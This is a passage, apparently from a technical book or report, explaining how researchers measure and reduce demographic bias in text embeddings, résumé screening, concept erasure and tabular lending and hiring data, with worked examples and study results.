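Names can also affect comparisons between whole passages. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro gently examines an injured bird and gives it food. In the second, Jelani does the same, in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 text-embedding models, 13 produced a higher similarity between the first and third stories than between the first and second. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarity was 0.808 for the first and third stories and 0.741 for the first and second.

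The name isn't the only possible reason, because the third story repeats the phrase "the injured bird" from the first, while the second has "the wounded bird". To isolate the effect of names, Manchanda and Shivaswamy took summaries of film plots and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. If a model ignored names, any two versions of a summary would have a cosine of 1. The average cosine ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model. Changing a country alters the content a little, but the similarity also fell when they changed only the people's names, even when all the new names came from the same country.

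They then wrote ten sets of three paragraphs. Each set had a query, a paragraph with the same meaning but different names, and a paragraph with a different meaning but the same names. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct match scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and thirteen models scored below that, including text-embedding-3-large at 0.21. When all three paragraphs in a set had the same names, every model scored at least 0.92, so the models could tell the meanings apart when names didn't interfere.

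Removing the names had nearly the same effect. When a language model deleted the names of people, places and organisations before the text-embedding models processed the paragraphs, every AUC rose to at least 0.94. In one set, a man runs to buy a cold drink. With the names, the paragraph with the same meaning scored 0.58, and the one in which he has stopped buying cold drinks scored 0.69. Without them, the scores were 0.80 and 0.47.

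These paragraphs were designed to mislead the models, so the improvement is larger than most users would see. On a more ordinary task, Manchanda and Shivaswamy compared similarity scores with people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Anonymization raised the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models, but only from 0.366 to 0.382 for text-embedding-3-large. The exception was a Voyage AI model, whose correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322. Anonymization also removes information that some searches need, such as which river or person a text is about.

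This evidence shows only that changing a name moves a passage's vector, not that a model treats one group's names worse than another's. A job advertisement doesn't usually contain a name that could match the applicant's, so researchers have to compare how different groups are ranked to find out who gains and who loses.

### Identical résumés in a simulated search

Wilson and Caliskan made this comparison with 554 real résumés and 571 job advertisements in nine occupations. They added a first name and the surname Williams to the top of each résumé. They used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Three text-embedding models, all based on the language model Mistral-7B, then ranked the résumés for each advertisement in the same occupation. The rankings involved more than three million comparisons.

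The category of secondary school teachers, for example, had 20 résumés. Giving each résumé 80 different names produced 1,600 documents, and the simulated search shortlisted the top 10 percent, or 160. If names had no effect, all 80 copies of a résumé would get the same score. The shortlist would then contain every copy of the two best résumés, and every group would have an equal share. Wilson and Caliskan tested whether the actual shares differed significantly from equality for each of the 27 combinations of three models and nine occupations. The table gives the results.

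| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's, women's | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men's, Black men's | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women's, Black women's | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black men's, Black women's | 14.8% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| White men's, White women's | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

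Black men's names did worst, with White men's names favoured over them in every test. Men's names were favoured more often overall, even though women's names were favoured more often within each racial group. Both results can be true because each comparison used a different pool of documents, but the mismatch makes the overall preference for men less convincing. The pattern may not apply to other kinds of model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), most newer chat models favoured female candidates when they judged résumés.

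The result for race depends on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to reflect the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. When they used White names that were about equally common, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

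The first set of names gives a better idea of what typical applicants could expect. The second comes closer to isolating race, but neither set isolates it cleanly. The White women's names include May and Hope, and the Black men's names include Jackson. All three are also common as ordinary words or surnames, so counting how often they occur is a poor measure of how often people with those first names appear in a model's training text. The experiment is strong evidence that a name alone can change a shortlist, but much weaker evidence that the model is responding to race rather than to how familiar the name is.

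When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 63 to 85.2 percent. A name makes up a larger part of a short document, so it has more influence on the vector. This could disadvantage young applicants, who have less experience to list.

The significance tests treat the documents as independent, but each résumé appears in the pool 80 times. Some of the significant differences may therefore be less certain than they seem. The study simulates a search rather than testing a commercial product. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that few laws require audits of real hiring systems.

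### A token-level audit of name changes

When a change of name alters a score, a single passage vector doesn't show which part of the query was affected. Some search systems keep one vector per token, which makes this easier to trace. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied one of them, ColBERTv2. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the results:

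score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of a query token and dⱼ is the vector of a document token. Because the score is a sum, the difference between two scores is also a sum, with one term for each query token. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a short profile scored 2.47 with the name Neha and 2.72 with Jasmine. The term for "doctor" was 0.011 higher with Neha, but the term for "who" was 0.030 lower, and the other terms together were also lower.

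Kong combined 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates to make 55,440 name swaps. On average, "who", "is", "an" and the question mark changed 1.44 times as much as "experienced" and the name of the profession. An auditor could easily take this for a sign of bias, because "who" has nothing to do with anyone's qualifications. To check, Kong ran a smaller set of tests with other kinds of edits. The table shows the average change in score, as a proportion of the mean of the two scores, and the ratio of the change in the first group of words to the change in the second.

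| Edit | Average change in score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One name for another, such as Emily and Lakisha | 0.114 | 1.39 |
| An invented string, such as "Zephyrox", for Emily | 0.137 | 1.59 |
| One number word for another | 0.015 | 1.61 |

The ratio was no lower for numbers and invented strings than for names, so it cannot show whether the model is responding to a person's identity. The size of the change cannot show this either, because names moved scores far more than numbers did, but invented strings, which belong to no social group, moved them even more. Unfamiliar spelling, or the number of pieces into which the tokenizer splits a name, may explain part of the change.

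This doesn't show that the model ignores identity. Replacing Emily with "Zephyrox" isn't a neutral edit, because it removes a recognisable name. Kong also tried to predict how each of 60 names affected the first group of words. Race and gender together accounted for 11 percent of the variation, sequences of letters for 13 percent, and both combined for 19 percent. Since spelling and social group are related, these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

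The comparison of edits uses only five pairs per type, and Kong computed the scores in a non-standard way. The exact numbers may therefore not apply to search systems in use, but the reasoning applies more widely. An auditor who finds that scores change between Emily and Lakisha should also measure how much they change between two names from the same group. There would be good evidence that the scores depend on the group only if the change between groups were larger than the change within a group, and in the same direction for most pairs.

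### Scoring applicants on a rubric

Even if employers delete names before embedding résumés, other clues remain. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which words such as "cared" and "volunteered" were more common in women's résumés, and words such as "repaired" and "competed" were more common in men's. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes replacing the free-form embedding with a list of scores on criteria that experts consider relevant.

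The study used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions staff helped define 396 criteria, such as those on coursework, grades, work experience and letters of recommendation. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored each application on these criteria. The scores for each application still form a vector, but every dimension has a meaning that a person can check.

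Isley and colleagues tested how much each type of vector revealed about gender by training models to predict it. The AUC, which would be 50 percent for random guessing, was 99.6 percent with ordinary embeddings. It fell only to 81.3 percent when they replaced names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender with neutral wording before embedding the text. With the rubric scores, it was 61.7 percent.

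A model that can infer gender can also reproduce past discrimination. Isley and colleagues simulated this by treating the real admissions scores as fair and altering them. On average, they added b points to men's scores and subtracted b points from women's. They trained models to predict the altered scores, then ran a paired test that changed the signs of gender in each application. For ordinary embeddings, the expected gap in favour of men was

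gap = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

Changing the gender cues raised the predicted probability that an applicant was a man by 0.91. When b is 1, a male version of an application scores about 1.2 points higher than a female version, on a scale from 4 to 20. When b was 2.5, the largest value tested, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women. The models that used the rubric showed almost no gap at any value of b, and the applicants they ranked highest had better real scores on average.

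The −0.64 means that ordinary embeddings slightly favoured women even when the training scores were fair. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant information, such as details of past academic performance, and that the model used gender as a proxy for it. A model can therefore fail a paired test even if it learned from fair decisions.

The experiment gives the rubric some advantages. The admissions staff helped write the criteria, and their scores served as the correct answers, so the rubric was bound to contain most of what determined those answers. The discrimination was also artificial and depended directly on gender. Real discrimination can also work through legitimate criteria. If past staff undervalued public service, and more women than men had done it, the model would learn to give public service too little weight. A paired test would miss this, just as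 it misses a penalty for career breaks.

Isley and colleagues tested a related case by adding points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men than women had. The rubric model showed no gap in the paired test, but the rubric recorded students' degree subject, so the quality of the students the model selected fell as the bonus grew.

A good rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and a language model has to apply it fairly. Leaving out group membership protects applicants from direct discrimination, but it can be a drawback where that information has a legitimate use. For example, some medical risks differ between groups, and a doctor using a rubric that left out sex or ethnicity might miss them.

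## Whether bias in embeddings leads to biased decisions

In the admissions study, the rubric removed most signs of gender from the vectors, and the gap between male and female versions of an application almost disappeared. Researchers who try to remove bias from embeddings often assume that doing so will also make decisions less biased. Intrinsic measures, such as the word-association test (WEAT), measure bias in the embeddings themselves, while extrinsic measures, such as the share of qualified women a system rejects, measure bias in what the finished system decides or produces. An intrinsic measure is a poor guide to discrimination unless the extrinsic measure falls when it does.

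### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming this assumption, so they tested it on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. They then made some embeddings less biased and others more biased than normal, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors.

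They trained a system on top of each set of embeddings to either work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The WinoBias benchmark tests the pronoun task with pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". The extrinsic measures were gaps between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

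WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with these gaps across the experiments. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, it was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. The direction of the bias also depended on the algorithm. With unaltered fastText embeddings, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

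### How mismatched measures hide a link

The standard WEAT lists compare words for mathematics, science or careers with words for the arts or family, while WinoBias is about occupations. A hypothetical example with three sets of embeddings shows why this difference matters.

| Embeddings | Gender association of school subjects | Gender association of occupations | Gap in the pronoun task |
|---|---|---|---|
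| A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10 points |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 20 points |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 15 points |

The gap rises in exact proportion to the association of occupations, giving a correlation of 1. But a tester who measured only school subjects would find a correlation of −0.5 and conclude that intrinsic bias has no harmful effect.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting and took the WEAT words from the extrinsic tests. For WinoBias, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91 with these words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists. They also used the same words to choose which associations to alter, so the high correlations apply to a very favourable case, in which a developer changes exactly the associations that the task depends on.

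For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and correlations with WEAT ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task depends directly on the link between two words, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Opposite changes in precision and recall can also cancel out in the F1 score, which combines the two. If a system flags one group's tweets too readily, its precision for that group falls but its recall rises. A precision of 0.8 with a recall of 0.6 gives the same F1 score as a precision of 0.6 with a recall of 0.8.

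A WEAT score of 0 also doesn't guarantee unbiased decisions, even when WEAT scores correlate well with bias in those decisions. In the pronoun task, embeddings with a score of 0 still led to an F1 score about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others.

### Stereotypes and decisions in large language models

Two studies from 2025 examine the same question in large language models. They use "intrinsic" more loosely, to describe the probabilities a model assigns before anyone adapts it to a task.

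Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided mismatched measures by applying the same one to two prompt formats. They gave Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B the 3,160 WinoBias sentences, first as text to continue and then as multiple-choice questions. For each of 40 occupations, they took the rate at which the model chose it in sentences with a male pronoun and subtracted the rate in sentences with a female one. These differences correlated at 0.94 or more between the two formats in every model. On a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlation was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

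These correlations compare occupations within a model, not models with different amounts of bias. They show that a model linking carpenters with men in one format also does so in the other, but they don't show that reducing the first bias would reduce the second. Sivakumar and colleagues claim only a correlation. The size of the bias can also differ between formats even when the pattern is the same. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22 percent when the model continued the text and 10 percent when it answered questions.

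The answers can change even when the model's parameters stay fixed. When the researchers began each question by stating that most people in a stereotypically female job are men, or that most people in a stereotypically male job are women, the average bias of Llama 3 8B fell from 28 to 9 percent. A biased model therefore doesn't have to give equally biased answers, but no prompt worked reliably in all four models.

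In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing cause and effect because they changed the models themselves. They trained the models on questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training made the stereotypical answer less probable and the other more probable, and penalised any difference between the two. The researchers then trained the models further to predict whether a person has a job, earns over $50,000 or is a good credit risk.

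The first column of figures below gives the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. The other columns give the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions. Each cell shows the value without the stereotype training, then with it.

| Model | Stereotype | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
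| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The stereotype gaps shrank by 85 to 93 percent, but the income gaps shrank by only 2 to 3 percent. Eight of the nine gaps in predictions narrowed, while the ninth, Llama's credit gap, more than doubled. This result is statistically significant (p = 0.019) in a test that counts only the direction of each change, so a change of 0.002 counts as much as one of 0.07. The test also treats three models' results on the same data as independent. Arzaghi and colleagues accept that their experiments don't establish a direct relationship between the two kinds of bias.

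The effect is probably small partly because the descriptions of people state their sex. If more men than women in the training data earn over $50,000, the model can learn this from the task itself, whatever it previously associated with women and loans. In one case, changing both the model and the data worked better than changing either alone. When Arzaghi and colleagues used Llama only to produce embeddings for the employment task, the gap was 0.084. It fell to 0.071 with the stereotype training, to 0.080 when they instead added gender-swapped copies of the training examples, and to 0.014 with both.

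### Reading gender from biographies

Researchers can also use probing to check whether embeddings contain information about an attribute. They train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from embeddings, then test it on embeddings it has not seen. They often use Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 online biographies labelled by occupation (one of 28) and gender (male or female).

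In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used BERT to turn each biography into a vector. A probe identified the person's gender correctly 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for always guessing the more common gender. A second classifier, trained to predict occupation, was right about 80 percent of the time.

To measure fairness, they computed how often the occupation classifier recognised, say, female surgeons as surgeons, and compared this with the rate for male surgeons. They combined the differences for all occupations into one figure:

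gap = √(average of (women's rate − men's rate)²)

For example, differences of 20 and −10 points in two occupations would give a gap of 15.8 points. The actual gap was 15.6 points. Women tended to have the advantage in occupations with many women, and the correlation between the difference and women's share of the occupation was 0.84.

### Linear erasure

Concept erasure changes embeddings so that a probe can no longer read an attribute, while keeping as much other information as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier trained in any of the usual ways can do no better than ignoring the embedding if, and only if, all groups have the same average embedding. Their formula achieves this with the smallest possible change:

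r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part along which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original embedding. It uses labelled data, whereas the early projection method used word pairs.

Suppose that after rescaling, women's biographies average (0.3, 0.4) and men's (−0.3, −0.4). The averages differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A biography at (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 onto this direction, so erasure moves it to (0.4, −0.3). Both averages move to (0, 0).

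Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If half the women are at −1, the other half at 1 and all the men at 0, both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly by their distance from 0.

Gender can also remain readable within each occupation. Suppose 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. In a one-dimensional embedding, female nurses are at 5, male nurses at 8, female surgeons at 0 and male surgeons at 3. Both genders average 4, so LEACE would change nothing, although a simple cutoff separates men from women in either job. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a task has two possible answers and the answer is associated with the attribute, no method can equalise the averages both overall and within each answer without destroying the linear information the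 task needs. They recommend testing for leakage among people with the same answer, because occupation alone reveals something about gender.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Nonlinear methods are designed to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD searches for a projection onto fewer dimensions in which women's and men's vectors have the same distribution. MUtE (Saillenfest, 2026) first predicts the gender, then transforms the two groups' vectors differently so that their distributions match. The table compares both with KRaM, a method from 2023.

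| Embeddings | Gender read correctly | Occupation predicted correctly | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 99.4% | 80.0% | 15.6 points |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 points |
| LEOPARD, 50 of 768 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 points |
| MUtE | close to chance | 70.2% | 9.1 points |

Erasure roughly halves the gap, but it leaves the occupation classifier wrong almost half the time, so the classifier would be of little use. Keeping 250 dimensions with LEOPARD leaves occupation accuracy at 70.1 percent and the gap at 10.6 points. The correlation between the differences and women's share of each occupation falls from 0.84 to 0.13, so the remaining differences mostly don't follow the gender balance of the jobs. Some may be noise from occupations with few women or few men.

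Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further. They train one network to convert an embedding into a new vector and another to rebuild the original from that vector and the person's gender. The training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence of the new vector on gender

The second network receives gender separately, so the new vector can omit it and still preserve everything else. λ sets how strongly training penalises gender information left in the vector. With BERT, a probe predicted gender correctly about 56 percent of the time, while occupation accuracy was about 74 percent. At a similar level of leakage, the best earlier method reached 56 percent occupation accuracy, or 61 percent when it could use the occupation labels.

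This method's theoretical guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, but occupation isn't independent of gender. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

### Why a readable attribute may go unused

If gender information is completely erased from an embedding, a system that takes only that embedding as input cannot use gender itself. But a probe's success in detecting gender doesn't show that an occupation classifier uses it, because the probe is trained to detect gender and the classifier may give that information little weight.

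In another experiment, Saillenfest trained occupation classifiers on 50,000 unchanged embeddings plus a copy of each in which MUtE had switched the gender. The gap between women and men fell from 17.1 to 10.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 76.1 percent. The classifiers still worked with ordinary embeddings, in which gender was as readable as before, but their predictions depended on it less.

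A researcher could test whether a system uses gender by switching only the gender in each embedding and counting how many decisions change and in which direction. This paired test resembles the character-by-character test of dialect problems, which changed only the token splitting. As a control, the researcher could shift the embeddings equally far in a random direction, because any disturbance might alter some decisions.

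In practice, it is hard to change only the gender in an embedding. Saillenfest converted altered embeddings back into text. With MUtE, 85 percent of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 46 and 65 percent for two simpler methods, but MUtE also changed more of the other wording. In one biography, "he" became "she", but the location of a college also changed from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. If a classifier then predicted a different occupation, either change could be the cause.

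Complete erasure has a similar problem, since a drop in accuracy may mean either that the classifier used gender or that the method removed other useful information. The evidence is more convincing if switching the gender in the embedding and editing only the gendered words in the text both shift decisions in the same direction. Saillenfest also warns that erasing one attribute can make a model rely more on proxies, so developers who remove gender from the embeddings still have to compare the finished system's decisions for women and men.

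## Testing tabular data

Comparing decisions for women and men is easiest when the data form a table. Each person is a row, and the columns can hold their group, features and outcome. A bank's table might list each applicant's sex, income and debts, the model's score, the bank's decision and whether the customer repaid the loan. Paired tests are also easy, because the tester only has to change the entry in the sex column. But paired tests are useful only if the model receives that column, so most tests of tabular data are group comparisons.

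### Three measures of one lending table

Suppose a model gives each loan applicant an 80 or 20 percent chance of repaying, and the bank lends only to those with an 80 percent chance. The table also shows how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Score of 80%, approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 40 | 16 |
| Score of 20%, rejected | 50 | 80 |
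| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 10 | 16 |

The selection-rate ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's. Here it is 20% / 50% = 0.40.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the bank's approval rate among people who would repay. For group A it is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and for group B it is 16 out of 32, or 50 percent. The difference is 30 percentage points.

Calibration checks whether a score means the same thing in each group. Among applicants with a score of 80 percent, 80 percent repay in both groups: 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B. The lower score is also equally accurate for both groups. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet a reliable borrower in group B is much more likely to be turned away.

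The bank could equalise the true positive rates by approving about 31 of the 50 high-scoring applicants in group A. It would then reject about 19 people with the same score as those it approves in group B, and the selection-rate ratio would still be only 0.64. If it approved 20 people in group A, the approval rates would match, but group A's true positive rate would fall to 32 percent, compared with 50 percent for group B. To raise group B's true positive rate to 80 percent instead, the bank would have to lend to about 48 more people, of whom about 38 would default.

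A real bank doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. To estimate true positive rates, it would need to get repayment records from other lenders or approve a random sample of low-scoring applicants. The selection-rate ratio is much easier to audit because it doesn't require repayment data.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example is not due to a badly built model. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three reasonable conditions are almost always incompatible. The first is calibration within each group. The other two are that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and that the same is true of people who don't repay. These two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from decisions to scores.

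A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who repay. Let y be the average score of those who repay and x the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the division is impossible. In the lending example, the base rates are 50 percent in group A and 32 percent in group B. The average score of people who repay is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and the average score of people who don't repay is 0.32 and 0.24.

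The proof applies to human judgment as well as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee that a method will.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as lower-risk more often than Black defendants. Other researchers replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, and both findings can be correct.

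Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over the others. Calibration matters most when a judge or loan officer reads the score as a probability, while unequal error rates matter most to the people the errors harm. The base rates may also be wrong. If the table records new arrests instead of new crimes, and police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's base rate will be too high, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to these biased records.

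### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978, set a widely used US benchmark for the selection-rate ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. The guidelines also explain how an employer can show that a procedure with an adverse impact is job-related and necessary for the business.

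The ratio alone is unreliable in small samples. Suppose an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.60, which fails the rule, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80, which passes. A significance test shows that if the employer had chosen eight of these 20 applicants at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 65 percent of the time. The result is very weak evidence of discrimination, though it doesn't show that the employer was fair.

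Large samples have the opposite problem. If an employer hires 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.90 and passes the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. A tester therefore needs both the ratio, to measure the size of the gap, and a significance test, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a bank approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, but the second group is five times as likely to be rejected.

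Combining data from different departments or job types can create a gap between groups or conceal one. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report by Shrishak that the European Data Protection Board published in 2025, describes this effect in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university as a whole rejected women more often than men, but most departments rejected men more often. This happened because more of the women had applied to departments that accepted few people. A tester should therefore calculate the ratio for each department as well as for the whole organisation, and ask why some departments have fewer places.

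The guidelines may not remain in force for long. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the opinion doesn't have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. The EEOC's agenda projected a final decision for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other federal agencies could continue to use the guidelines.

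The four-fifths threshold has no special status outside the United States. Software often includes fairness measures based on it, but Shrishak warns that they are not valid in other countries. European Union law sets no fixed percentage for indirect discrimination. A ratio of 0.85 could therefore still support a claim in Germany, and 0.75 wouldn't be enough to prove one.

### Proxies for a deleted column

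Developers often try to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected column, but the remaining columns may contain proxies for it. Suppose a bank's staff approved 60 percent of applicants from group A and 40 percent from group B, although both groups were equally creditworthy. The groups were the same size, and 80 percent of group B lived in the north of the city while 80 percent of group A lived in the south. Each group's approval rate was the same in both areas.

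A developer then trains a model on these decisions, using only the applicants' postcodes. In the north, the past approval rate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 percent, and in the south it is 56 percent. If the model reproduces these rates, it approves 53.6 percent of group A and 46.4 percent of group B. Deleting the column has reduced the gap from 20 points to about 7. It has also lowered the approval rate for group A members in the north from 60 to 44 percent. With more proxies, such as first names or schools, the model could reproduce more of the original gap.

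A tester can start looking for proxies by comparing each column between groups. This can miss columns that reveal more about the protected attribute together than separately, so the tester should also train a probe, like those used for embeddings, to predict the attribute from all the other columns.

A correlation doesn't show whether a column is a legitimate basis for a decision. Income may differ between groups, for example, but it also affects whether a person can repay a loan. Shrishak recommends causal analysis, in which the tester draws a graph of how the variables influence one another. The graph can show that ethnicity affects postcode through housing segregation, while postcode has no plausible effect of its own on repayment. The tester needs to know the setting to draw the graph, and the analysis can take a lot of computation for a large table.

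The tester also needs to know whether the model uses the proxy. One method is to shuffle a column's values between applicants, run the model again and measure how much the predictions change. In *Encoding Matters*, Kopp, Maudet and colleagues use the average size of this change to measure how much the model relies on a column. To connect this reliance to discrimination, a tester would also check whether shuffling the column shrinks the gap between groups. Shuffling can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so a large change isn't always meaningful.

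Software can do only part of this work. In March 2024 Shrishak found that IBM's AIF360, a free package for measuring and reducing bias, required users to specify the protected group and did not account for proxies.

### How categories become numbers

Many models need numbers, so developers convert columns such as ethnicity or country of birth. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would imply an order that doesn't exist. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own column, with a 1 for people in the category and a 0 for everyone else. Target encoding uses a single column and replaces each category with the average outcome of its members in the training data.

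*Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes* (Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with five people from the COMPAS data. The last column adds a correction called smoothing.

| Ethnicity in the data | People | People with outcome 1 | One-hot | Target | Target with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
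| Caucasian | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Hispanic | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

With plain target encoding, one person's outcome determines the encoded value for every later African-American defendant. Even five people are too few, because if a group's true rate is 30 percent, an estimate from five people has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for an estimate from 500.

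Smoothing moves the estimates for small groups towards the overall rate:

value = λ × group's rate + (1 − λ) × overall rate, with λ = n / (n + m)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and the developer chooses m. In the table, m is 4 and the overall rate is 0.40. With only one African-American person, λ is 0.2 and the value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. One-hot encoding doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still has to learn the effect of each category from the same few people.

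Mougan and colleagues trained three types of model on the full COMPAS data. Including ethnicity improved the predictions but widened the gaps between groups, in some cases about tenfold. One-hot encoding gave similar results to plain target encoding. Adding random noise to the target values, another common correction, at first narrowed the gaps with little loss of performance. Smoothing also helped two of the models but had almost no effect on the third, which used decision trees. Trees depend mainly on the order of the values, which smoothing often leaves unchanged.

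As the noise increased, predictions became much worse for Asian and Native American defendants, two groups that each made up less than 1 percent of the data, but only slightly worse for African-American defendants, who made up 44 percent. A developer who looked only at the average gap could miss this difference. The models predicted COMPAS's risk category, not whether people reoffended, so the experiment shows how encoding affects a model's agreement with COMPAS.

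Combining columns makes small groups even smaller. When Mougan and colleagues combined ethnicity and marital status, they got 46 categories. Even with both columns left out of the model, the largest gap in true positive rates between the combined groups was 0.16, compared with 0.015 for ethnicity alone and 0.08 for marital status alone.

Kopp and colleagues found that one-hot encoding, the method that Mougan and colleagues criticise, usually gave the most accurate predictions. But it also generally made models rely more on the encoded columns, which helps when a column contains useful information but could do harm when the column is ethnicity. Kopp and colleagues also found that using different encodings for different columns can make a model rely too much on some of them, so they recommend one encoding for the whole table. They trained small neural networks on only 100 examples at a time,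 so this may matter less with more data.

### Repairing the training data

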